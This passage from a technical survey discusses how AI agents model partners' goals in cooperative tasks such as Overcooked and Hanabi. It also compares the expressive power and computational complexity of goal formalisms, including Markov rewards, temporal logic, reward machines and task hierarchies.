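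Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to test coordination more directly. The requested recipe changes during the game, one cook often can't see it, and delivering the wrong dish loses 20 points. The cook who knows the recipe may have to reveal it by pressing a button, start the dish as a demonstration, or send signals whose meaning the cooks haven't agreed on. Extra starting states don't solve these problems.

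In 2026, language models greatly improved on earlier results in these tasks by writing the policies as computer programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the rules and two hours to write and improve a program. The model could test its program only with copies of that program, but it was told that the final partner would come from a separate run. The programs then played without further help from the model. For each kitchen, the table compares the best of four earlier methods with programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. All scores are averages with partners from separate runs of the same method.

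| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| New signals, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| New signals, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. The models may share background knowledge that helps their programs coordinate, but they probably hadn't memorised solutions, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two newly designed ones.

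Shared conventions still help. In the card game Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points with this bot, and 20.3 when the model had read a description of the conventions. The best earlier method scored 5.6 with the bot, and the bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. The experiments had no human partners, so they don't show how well the programs would work with people.

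### Do these agents represent goals anyway?

The programs are readable, and several contain explicit models of the partner. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, a cook written by Claude Fable 5.1 assigns probabilities to 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing. It updates these probabilities after deliveries and uses them to choose a dish. A sender written by GPT-6 Astra keeps probabilities for how the cook will interpret each signal. Another of GPT-6 Astra's programs, a cook, infers the recipe from the ingredient in its partner's hand. Nobody told the models to represent goals, but their programs store an estimate of which dish the partner is trying to get made.

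Ordinary neural networks are harder to interpret. Researchers often examine them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a piece of information from the network's internal activity. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) applies linear probes to agents trained with MADDPG, a method in which agents learn together but later act on their own observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. The probe's task was to predict, from one agent's internal activity, where each of the others would end up.

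From the first hidden layer, the probe predicted correctly 55% to 80% of the time, depending on how far the episode had progressed, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions from the raw observations were close to chance, so the network had made the information easier to extract. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the agent uses the information to choose its actions. Some of the probe's accuracy may also reflect a simple rule, such as expecting each agent to go to the nearest landmark.

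These figures come from training that shuffled the agents' order in every episode. With ordinary MADDPG, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could succeed by always giving the same answer. These preferences also made the agents work less well with unfamiliar partners. Teams covered all three landmarks in 55% of episodes when the agents had trained together, but in only 31% when one trained agent joined two that always went to fixed landmarks. With shuffling, the rates were 43% and 40%. An agent that learns "the third agent goes to the third landmark" may predict familiar partners almost perfectly without learning to infer anyone's intentions.

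What an agent represents also depends on what it needs to decide. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* uses probes to study Overcooked agents that had a memory and were trained only to deliver soup. Their partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served. At the start of an episode, probes for the partner's speed did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. They worked best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign them a subtask, and much less well on agents that couldn't influence what their partners did. This is evidence that agents can learn useful partner models without being told to, but the probes tested for abilities rather than goals, so it doesn't show that those models contain goals.

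### Programs, free text and traits

Language models can also describe a partner while the observer watches it. *Hypothetical Minds*, a system from 2024, writes hypotheses about another player's strategy in ordinary sentences and favours those that predict that player's behaviour well. ROTE, built by Jha, Huang and colleagues, writes the hypotheses as short Python programs. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so that one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. It then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, with a higher prior for shorter ones.

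With six actions and ε = 0.1, for example, a program gets a likelihood of 0.9 for a step it predicted and 0.02 for one it didn't. If only one of two programs predicted a step, that step therefore multiplies the odds in that program's favour by 45.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents patrolled or moved coloured blocks, and in a simulated household. It predicted actions more accurately than a network trained to imitate the agents, a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM. In the grid world, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. ROTE also observed agents for 20 steps in one grid and then predicted their next ten actions in another. Its accuracy fell but was still higher than that of the alternatives, and it did not need to write new programs.

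These tests suited scripts, because the ten people whose actions ROTE predicted were acting out scripts that the researchers had given them. The language models in the comparison had at most 16 billion parameters, whereas AutoToM's earlier results came from the much more capable GPT-4o. People still predicted some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, better than ROTE did. In the household, where agents couldn't see everything, forcing the programs into a rigid script made predictions worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

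A description of a partner can be much less detailed than a program. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues had language-model agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits, four related to warmth (including trustworthiness) and four to competence (including reliability). The agents wrote down evidence for each rating and consulted the profile before acting.

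They tested this in two repeated games, including the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the highest reward but only if both players do it. Scripted opponents varied in how often they chose to cooperate and how often they succeeded in carrying out their choice, so an observer could learn to distinguish an unwilling partner from an incompetent one. In the stag hunt, the agent's score for choosing the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.75. These opponents had the kind of fixed traits that the method is designed to detect, but the method also improved performance by 3% to 29% in more complex multi-agent tasks.

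### Habit or goal

Defenders of explicit goals reply that knowing a partner's goal still helps predict its behaviour when the situation changes. Suppose the partner has always walked left to the board, and someone swaps the board and the rack. An observer that has learned "walks left" expects the partner to go left again, while one that has inferred the goal expects it to go right. E3T's zero scores in new kitchens show how little a learned prediction may transfer. But the agent trained on many kitchens did transfer, as did ROTE's programs. Neither needed a separate model of goals, although a program that searches for the board effectively contains one. The task in the new kitchens was still to deliver onion soup, so they didn't test whether the agent trained on many kitchens could cope with a partner that had a different goal.

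People can also inspect an explicit goal. If a robot's records show that it thinks its owner wants a plate, the owner can correct it if that's wrong. A trained network is harder to inspect, and even a good probe recovers only what its designer thought to look for. But people can also read a program or a trait profile, so this advantage isn't unique to formal goals. A stronger argument for formal goals is that correct predictions are enough for an agent to stay out of its partner's way, but not to help it.

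To decide between the two views, researchers would need an experiment in which habits and goals lead to different actions and the observer has to cooperate as well as predict. One observer would infer goals and the other would predict behaviour directly, but both would have the same data, computing time and planner for choosing their own actions. Both would work with people who had chosen their own aims, including some that were missing from the first observer's list of possible goals. Partway through, the experimenters would move the dishes or block the usual route, then compare the teams' scores over the next few minutes.

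If the observer that inferred goals recovered faster even with people whose aims it had not considered, its extra assumptions would be worth making. If it recovered faster only when the true goal was among those it considered, the better choice would depend on how well designers can list people's aims in advance. If the observer that did not infer goals did just as well throughout, this kind of teamwork would not require a formal goal.

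## Which goals each formalism can express

An observer represents its partner's goal in some formalism, and it can't infer a goal that the formalism can't express. Each formalism can express goals that some of the others can't, so expressiveness is the first difference between the positions.

Whether one formalism expresses more than another depends on what it has to pick out:

- final states, such as those in which the partner is at the rack;
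- sequences, such as every way of visiting the board and then the rack;
- policies that count as acceptable;
- a ranking of all policies from best to worst.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes is an example. Rankings of policies are much harder to express. Skalse and Abate test for them because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also put the imperfect ones in the right order. Observers need rankings too, for example when someone else is using the board and the partner may have to settle for the rack.

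Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the ranking test into a definition. Let Ord_X(E) be the set of policy rankings that formalism X can produce in environment E. Then X expresses at least as much as Y if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E.

### Five goals

Suppose the partner may have any of these goals:

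1. Reach the rack.
2. Visit the board, then the rack, and never the stove, which stands in an alcove off the corridor.
3. Serve tomato soup or onion soup, valuing tomato three times as much.
4. Follow a recipe with nested steps. The recipe calls for any number of spoonfuls of sugar, then the same number of spoonfuls of flour.
5. Help whichever of two teammates is behind, so that the lower of their two totals is as high as possible.

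The state shows where everyone is, what they are holding and which ingredients are in the bowl, but not amounts or past events. In the table, "with memory" means that the formalism can express the goal only if the designer adds a record of the relevant events to the state. "Up to a limit" means that the formalism can express the goal only if the number it has to track has a fixed maximum.

| Goal | Final-state condition | Temporal logic | Markov reward | Reward machine | Task hierarchy |
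| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the rack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board, then rack, never the stove | With memory | Yes | With memory | Yes | Yes |
| One dish worth three times another | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recipe with nested steps | With memory | Up to a limit | With memory | Up to a limit | Yes |
| Help whoever is behind | No | No | With memory | Up to a limit | No |

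**Reaching the rack** is easy to express in all of the formalisms. It is a condition on the final state, and temporal logic only needs to add "eventually" to it. A reward function can subtract 1 for each step until the partner arrives, and a reward machine (a small automaton that outputs rewards) can do the same. A hierarchy needs one method that takes a step and repeats the task, and another that ends the task at the rack.

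**Visiting the board first** can't be expressed as a goal about the final state, because the partner ends up at the rack either way. Temporal logic can express the order and the ban on the stove directly. A hierarchy can use two ordered subtasks, with movement methods that leave out the stove. A Markov reward can't express the order, because the partner is in the middle of the corridor twice and has to head for the board the first time and the rack the second. For any Markov reward, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. That policy can't follow the required route, so the reward can't make the route better than every alternative.

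Valuing one dish three times as much as another matters when the partner has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it can have onion soup for certain, or try for tomato soup and perhaps end up with nothing. If onion soup is worth 1, tomato soup 3 and no soup 0, the partner should try for tomato when the chance of success is above one third. Under a formula that accepts either soup, the certain one is always the better choice, and under a formula that accepts only tomato, the gamble always is. A hierarchy can't express the one-third threshold either, since a plan either follows the methods or doesn't. Designers can attach numerical penalties to actions or methods, but those penalties then act as a reward function.

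The "three times" is meaningful only relative to having no soup. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words, in that a reward's meaning lies in the preferences it stands for. Different rewards can stand for the same preferences. For example, values of 1, 2 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, 1 and 3, even though 4 is twice 2 and 3 is three times 1.

A Markov reward can't express the goal of **helping whoever is behind** if the state doesn't record earlier turns, even when the partner has only two turns. Each turn adds 1 to the total of the teammate it helps, so the partner should help each of the two teammates once. But helping the first always earns some fixed reward a, and helping the second always earns b. Helping each once therefore earns a + b, while helping the same teammate twice earns 2a or 2b. Since a + b is the average of 2a and 2b, it can't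 be higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only if the combination ranks policies as some weighted sum of those objectives would.

If the state records how far ahead each teammate is, the reward can be 1 whenever the lower of the two teammates' totals rises. Logic and hierarchies can express a threshold, such as both teammates finishing three dishes, and the rule "help whoever is behind" if the state records who is behind. But neither ranks outcomes by the lower total, with five better than four and four better than three.

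Skalse and Abate's version of this goal compares the teammates' average totals over many runs, and even a reward function with memory can't express it. A partner that tosses a coin and gives both turns to the winner raises each teammate's average by 1, so it does as well as a partner that shares. But any reward function gives the coin-tosser the average of its scores for the two lopsided outcomes, which can't be higher than the better of the two.

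A type could reproduce the behaviour of all five partners, but an observer couldn't tell from the behaviour alone that the partner would prefer onion soup to no soup.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

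One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. The state is the agent's position, and the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes all four of these policies better than every other policy.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a cook may walk around a central counter in either direction but must not turn round. The cook passes through every position either way. If both directions are optimal, then both steps are optimal in every position, so stepping back and forth is optimal too. If one direction is not optimal, then by a standard result about MDPs, changing its step in some single position would improve it. The improved policy turns round at that position, so an unacceptable policy does better than an acceptable one.

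An observer that fitted one Markov reward to this cook's walks might value a step in either direction equally everywhere. Under the noisy-rational rule, it would then expect the cook to turn round half the time, and would give five more steps in the same direction a probability of only 3%. It could avoid this by treating "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" as separate goals and inferring which one the cook has on each walk. Its predictions would then be good, but it would still misunderstand the cook, and might spend effort clearing the clockwise route when the cook would have been just as happy to go anticlockwise.

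Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that describes a partner perfectly in one environment may therefore be wrong in another.

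*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which rewards are enough to express a goal, for agents that may base their actions on the whole history. According to Abel and Ho's summary, a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for maximising expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary from one experience to another.

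One of these axioms rules out cycles. If a partner prefers salad to soup, soup to pasta and pasta to salad, no scores can fit these preferences, because salad would have to score higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that pooled preferences may not fit any single reward. An observer that treats three cooks as one partner could have this problem even if each cook's preferences are consistent, because majority votes can form a cycle.

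### Logic and rewards compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first formalism can express every objective the second can. Reward machines can express every objective that Markov rewards can, as well as some that Markov rewards can't. Temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express some objectives that the other can't.

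A formula can only be true or false, so every deterministic policy in a deterministic environment scores 1 or 0. This means no formula can rank three such policies in strict order, which rewards can do easily.

However, temporal logic can express absolute prohibitions that rewards can't. Suppose the partner works forever and touches the stove with probability ε at each step. Its chance of never touching the stove is 1 if ε is zero and 0 if ε is any fixed positive number. The formula "never touch the stove" therefore ranks the careful partner, with ε = 0, above all the careless ones and ranks the careless ones equally. With discounted rewards, a tiny change in a policy can change its value only slightly, so a reward that gives every careless partner the same value must give the careful one that value too. Reward machines have the same limitation. It matters less for tasks that end, where a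 large enough penalty usually keeps a partner away from the stove.

Some formalisms in the comparison can express far more, and an explicit ranking of all policies can express any objective under Subramani and colleagues' definition. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. Their ordering of the formalisms covers only policies that depend only on the current state, and they report that not all the results carry over to policies with memory.

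### What a hierarchy adds

*Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2014) compares planning formalisms by treating each action as a symbol and each plan as a word. The set of all plans for a problem is then a formal language, and linguists and computer scientists already classify formal languages by how much memory it takes to recognise them. An automaton with a fixed number of states can recognise any regular language. For a context-free language, the automaton can also need a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. The standard example of a language that needs a stack is one in which every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket.

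Höller and colleagues prove that hierarchies in which every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order can describe exactly the context-free languages. The sugar and flour recipe needs only two methods for its single compound task, "mix":

- add a spoonful of sugar, mix, add a spoonful of flour;
- do nothing.

Each use of the first method wraps another matching pair around whatever is inside it, so the possible plans are one sugar and one flour, two sugars and two flours, and so on.

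Suppose the observer has seen its partner add two spoonfuls of sugar and one of flour. With the hierarchy, it can predict that the partner will add exactly one more spoonful of flour. The plain goal condition "sugar and flour are in the bowl" is already true, so an observer that relied on it would conclude that the partner had finished, and might put the bowl in the oven.

STRIPS can't require a cook to stir exactly twice. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) shows this limit with an abstract example. An action in STRIPS adds and deletes the same facts every time, so a second stir straight after the first changes nothing. Any goal that holds after two stirs therefore already held after one. Designers can get around this by writing separate actions for the first and second stir. They can also let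 an action's effects depend on the state, which makes STRIPS exactly as expressive as finite automata.

A hierarchy can match the number of one kind of step to another without ordering its subtasks. In *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (2026), Lauer, Zhang and colleagues studied hierarchies with unordered subtasks. Their construction would handle the recipe with a method that adds one sugar and one flour in any order. The actions would enforce the order, because adding flour deletes a fact that adding sugar requires. The same construction works for equal amounts of three ingredients in a fixed order, which no context-free grammar can describe. Their more practical examples include a truck that has to make as many drives back as it made on the way out. They also prove that finding a plan in this formalism is in the same complexity class as finding one in STRIPS.

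Allowing for actions outside the hierarchy helps an observer cope with missing methods, but it may lose some of this expressiveness. Höller and colleagues show that hierarchies that let a planner insert any action can describe only some of the regular languages. If the partner adds three spoonfuls of sugar and one of flour, such an observer can treat two spoonfuls as extras and conclude the partner is following the recipe. Lowering the likelihood for each extra action, as in Zhang and colleagues' three-stage model, would reduce this problem.

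The difference between a hierarchy and a finite automaton also shrinks in a real kitchen. If the bowl holds ten spoonfuls, the partner can add at most five of each ingredient, and an automaton with 11 states and a failure state can recognise every correct sequence. The hierarchy is still shorter, because it needs two methods whatever the size of the bowl, whereas the automaton needs two more states for each additional pair of spoonfuls. In *Compilation Schemes*, Nebel (1999) uses "expressive power" in this other sense, to mean how concisely a formalism can describe planning problems and their plans.

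### Reward machines

Reward machines combine the sequences of temporal logic with the numbers of a reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a finite automaton that moves between states when certain events happen and determines the reward at each step. In one of their examples, an agent in an office earns 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it without stepping on any decorations. The machine for a partner that should visit the board, then the rack, and never the stove is very similar:

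| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board not yet visited | Partner reaches the board | Board visited | 0 |
| Board visited | Partner reaches the rack | Done | 1 |
| Either of these | Partner reaches the stove | Failed | 0 |

No other event changes the machine's state or earns a reward. The reward depends on history, but it is Markov again if the observer combines the partner's position and the machine's state into one state. Inverse planning then works as before. With a penalty of 1 per step and β = 1, a partner in the middle of the corridor steps towards the rack with probability 0.12 if it has not yet visited the board and 0.88 if it has.

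Designers can write a goal in a suitable temporal logic, translate it into a reward machine, and then change the rewards to reflect preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends these machines, which ordinarily give fixed rewards, to allow random ones. *RM-VLM* (2026) constructs reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, so an observer might be able to build one from what its partner says.

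A finite machine can't count without limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) solves part of this problem by adding a stack. In the paper's example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. It puts each move on the stack on the way in, then takes the moves off and reverses them on the way out. A stack can also handle the recipe, by holding one item for each spoonful of sugar not yet matched with flour.

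### What memory solves and what it costs

Defenders of reward functions can reply that many of these failures come from leaving something out of the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that Abel and colleagues' counterexamples concern rewards that are Markov over the original states. If the state of the cook at the counter also includes the direction of the last step, which roughly doubles the number of states, a reward of 1 for each step in the same direction is enough. Another option is to use several scores instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of scores can pick it out.

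Adding memory increases the number of states only modestly when one or two facts are enough, but ten yes-or-no facts can multiply it by 1,024. A stack can increase it much more. In the maze, a path of up to ten moves in four directions allows about 1.4 million different stacks. Varricchione and colleagues found that the agent can still choose its moves well even if its policy considers only the top item, which leaves five possibilities, including an empty stack. This works only for some tasks.

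Unlike a designer, an observer also has to decide which events to record before it knows the partner's goal, and it may start watching after the partner has begun. Suppose it finds the partner in the middle of the corridor and thinks it equally likely that the partner has or hasn't visited the board. If the partner's goal is to visit the board and then the rack, a step in each direction has a probability of 0.5.

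A more expressive formalism also gives the observer more possible explanations for the same behaviour. For example, three clockwise steps around the counter fit "always go clockwise", "never turn round" and "reach the far side". Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that many rewards can explain one behaviour, gets worse if rewards can depend on history, because more rewards then fit. Inferring richer goals therefore requires either more evidence or a stronger prior.

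None of these theorems shows how often real partners have goals that the simpler formalisms can't express. Abel and colleagues' random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want. Researchers could start with recordings of people playing Overcooked and look at moments when a player returns to an earlier state. They could compare a program that predicts the player's next action from the current state alone with one that also uses a short record of earlier events. Both programs would have to know the player's goal. Otherwise, the record could improve predictions by revealing which goal the player has, even if that goal doesn't depend on history.

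To be justified, a richer formalism would have to improve the team's score as well as the observer's predictions, because the observer may choose the same action with or without better predictions. For nested recipes, the need for a hierarchy depends on the depth of nesting. If people rarely keep track of more than three or four unfinished steps, a small reward machine can replace a hierarchy, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to write and faster to use.

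## What inferring and acting on goals costs in each formalism

The formalisms also differ in how much computation they require, which matters because an observer that takes a minute to infer its partner's goal is not much help if the partner moves every second. The observer needs computation for three tasks. It has to plan for a known goal, either to achieve it or to predict how a partner would pursue it, infer which goal the partner has, and choose its own actions to fit the partner's.

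### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the necessary time or memory grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. Five categories matter here:

- **P:** a program can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n².
- **NP:** a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
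- **PSPACE:** a program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP:** a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ. The solution itself may be exponentially long.
- **Undecidable:** no program gives the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NEXP-complete problems provably take more than polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

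*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference between polynomial and exponential time with two programs. For an input of size 20, a program that takes n² steps finishes in 4 milliseconds and one that takes 2ⁿ steps finishes in 10.5 seconds. At size 50, they take 25 milliseconds and about 357 years, respectively.

Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. Höller and colleagues' hierarchical recogniser found a plan for 99% of its Kitchen problems, although the general problem is undecidable.

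### Planning for a known goal

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. One reason is that plans can be very long. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. A planner can still determine whether a plan exists using little memory. To check whether it can reach the goal within a million steps, it can try every possible halfway state and check each half the same way. It remembers only about 20 halfway states at a time, but it repeats an enormous amount of work.

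Using simpler actions doesn't necessarily make planning easier. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, found that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, are still investigating the case with one precondition and one effect.

Forbidding actions from removing facts helps more, making the problem NP-complete. If actions also never require a fact to be false, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time by applying every available action until nothing new becomes true. Many fast recognisers use this simplification, which treats a cook who steps away from the middle of the corridor as being in both the old position and the new one.

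A planner can solve a fully observed MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, but there may be far too many states. In an Overcooked kitchen with 20 floor cells and one pot, two cooks can stand in 380 arrangements. Each cook can face four ways and hold an onion, a dish, a soup or nothing. The pot has 24 possible conditions, counting each stage of cooking. That makes about 2.3 million states. If each of ten counters can also be empty or hold one of those three items, there are about 2.4 trillion. MDPs therefore aren't really easier than STRIPS, because the time is polynomial only relative to a list of states that is exponentially longer than a STRIPS description.

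Hierarchical planning is harder still. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994) that no program can decide for every hierarchy whether a plan exists. A STRIPS plan never needs to visit a state twice, so only finitely many plans need checking, but a task in a hierarchy may require the agent to return to the same state many times, with no limit known in advance.

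The proof turns two context-free grammars into two tasks that an agent must carry out at the same time. The agent must alternate between the tasks, and each action for the second has to match the one just taken for the first. A plan exists only if the two grammars can generate the same string, a question known to be undecidable. The steps within each method are in a fixed order, so the difficulty comes from interleaving the two tasks, as a cook does when making soup and dessert together. A planner that tries every decomposition will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may otherwise run forever.

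Restricting the hierarchy can make the problem easier. The table gives the results for problems without variables. All of them come from Erol and colleagues except the last, which comes from Geier and Bercher's *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011).

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
| --- | --- |
| None | Undecidable |
| No task can contain itself, even indirectly | Decidable |
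| All tasks have a fixed order, including those the agent starts with | At most exponential time, and at least as hard as STRIPS |
| At most one compound task at a time, after all the single actions | PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS |
| Only single actions, in any order | NP-complete |
| Only single actions, in a fixed order | Polynomial time |
| The planner may insert any action | At most exponential memory |

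Most recipes never contain themselves, so they avoid the undecidable case. The recipe with equal amounts of sugar and flour does contain itself, but it has a fixed order.

### Inferring an unknown goal

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that goal recognition based on differences in plan cost is PSPACE-complete. This puts it in the same complexity class as planning, but the observer has to plan many times.

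Each time the observer updates its beliefs, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method calls a planner twice for each candidate goal, once to find an optimal plan that contains the observations and once to find an optimal plan that does not. With 20 candidate goals and an update after each of ten actions, that makes 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 calls. If the partner acts once a second, the observer has to make 40 calls between actions, so each can take at most 25 milliseconds.

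The number of calls grows quickly if the partner may be pursuing several goals at once, because each combination becomes a candidate of its own:

| Goals the partner may combine | Candidates | Planner calls for ten updates | Time at 25 milliseconds per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20 | 400 | 10 seconds |
| Up to two | 210 | 4,200 | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Up to three | 1,350 | 27,000 | 11 minutes |
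| Any number | 1,048,575 | 20,971,500 | 6 days |

An observer can almost halve these numbers by comparing the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations with the lowest-cost plan overall. The second plan doesn't depend on the observations, so the observer computes its cost only once for each goal, which reduces the total for 20 goals from 400 calls to 220. Meneguzzi and colleagues treat the two comparisons as effectively the same, but they can give different answers. In Ramírez and Geffner's example of an agent that moves up towards three goals, only the comparison that needs more calls favours the goal directly above the agent.

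Inverse planning does more of its computation in advance. The observer solves one MDP for each goal, which gives the probability of every action in every state. After that, ten updates for 20 goals take 200 lookups. This works well in the corridor but not in the kitchen, which has 2.4 trillion states. The observer also has to solve the MDPs again if someone moves the pot.

#### Checking whether actions fit a hierarchy

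Even checking whether a complete sequence of actions fits a task can be hard with a hierarchy. The observer must find a way to assign the actions to subtasks, whereas in classical planning it only has to follow the actions and see whether they reach the goal. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) prove in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this check is NP-complete, even if actions have no preconditions or effects and the hierarchy is only two levels deep.

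Their proof can be translated into a café. The café stocks five ingredients, and a record shows that the cook used six portions of each. The cook had these tasks:

- two batches, each of which takes all six portions of one ingredient;
- six dishes, each of which takes one portion of either of two ingredients;
- twelve garnishes, each of which takes one portion of anything.

The record fits these tasks only if the observer can choose two ingredients for the batches without using up both options for any dish. The observer has only ten pairs to try, but with 50 ingredients and 25 batches there would be about 126 trillion combinations.

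If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, the hierarchy is equivalent to a context-free grammar, so the observer can check a sequence of actions in polynomial time by parsing it.

An observer trying to help usually sees only the beginning of its partner's plan. It must determine whether the partner could complete the task from there, which includes solving a hierarchical planning problem. Behnke and colleagues show that this makes recognition from a partial sequence of actions undecidable in general. The problem is NP-complete if the observer knows that it has seen every action, but that case arises only after the partner has finished.

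#### When Bayesian inference is fast

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) shows that the three models in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments can be computed in polynomial time. None of these models lets the partner pursue several independent goals at once.

People often have several goals. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then sees him reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. Finding the most probable combination of goals is intractable in general, even if the observer already knows how probable each action is under each combination. Any planning needed to work out those probabilities adds further computation.

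Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for conditions that would make this inference fast. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary, either of two pairs of conditions is enough:

- The partner has few goals at once, and each goal has few possible values.
- Each goal has few possible values, and one combination is much more probable than the rest.

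In the first case, there are few combinations to check. For example, three goals with four possible values each make 64 combinations. The number of goals and the number of values per goal must both be small, because 20 yes-or-no goals make about a million combinations, and three goals with 1,000 possible values each make a billion. In the second case, the observer can discard unlikely combinations early.

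Inferring a partner's goals remains intractable even when the observer sees only a few actions and the partner has few to choose from. Also limiting the number of goals, or the number of values per goal, doesn't make it tractable. A short, simple episode can therefore be hard to interpret if the observer has to consider too many combinations of goals.

### Choosing a joint response

If both agents see the full state and one planner controls them, choosing their actions is an ordinary MDP. In Overcooked, the planner chooses among 36 pairs of actions at each step, rather than the six actions available to one agent.

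The problem becomes much harder if each agent sees something the other doesn't. Each agent then needs a policy that specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might make. The best policy for one agent depends on the other's, so the planner can't choose them separately. Suppose each agent receives one of two observations after every step and has two possible actions. For three steps, each agent has 128 policies, which makes 16,384 pairs. For five steps, each has about 2.1 billion policies, which makes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

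*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two agents with a limited number of steps, even though the agents share a reward and do all their planning together beforehand. The problem is this hard because the agents make separate observations while acting.

CIRL avoids this because only the human has private information, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce it to a single-agent problem. Such problems are PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. But CIRL's assumption fails when both agents have private information, as in a kitchen where each cook can see into a different room.

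An observer can also avoid planning for both agents by predicting its partner's policy and treating the partner as part of the environment. If the prediction is certain and the observer sees everything, it only has to solve an MDP. Bayesian Delegation gets much of its speed this way, because each agent acts as if the most probable allocation of subtasks were the true one. In the corridor, such an observer would prepare vegetables as soon as the board became more likely than the rack. At a probability of 0.6, preparing them has an expected value of 6 points, while waiting is worth 7.

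### Landmarks and linear programming

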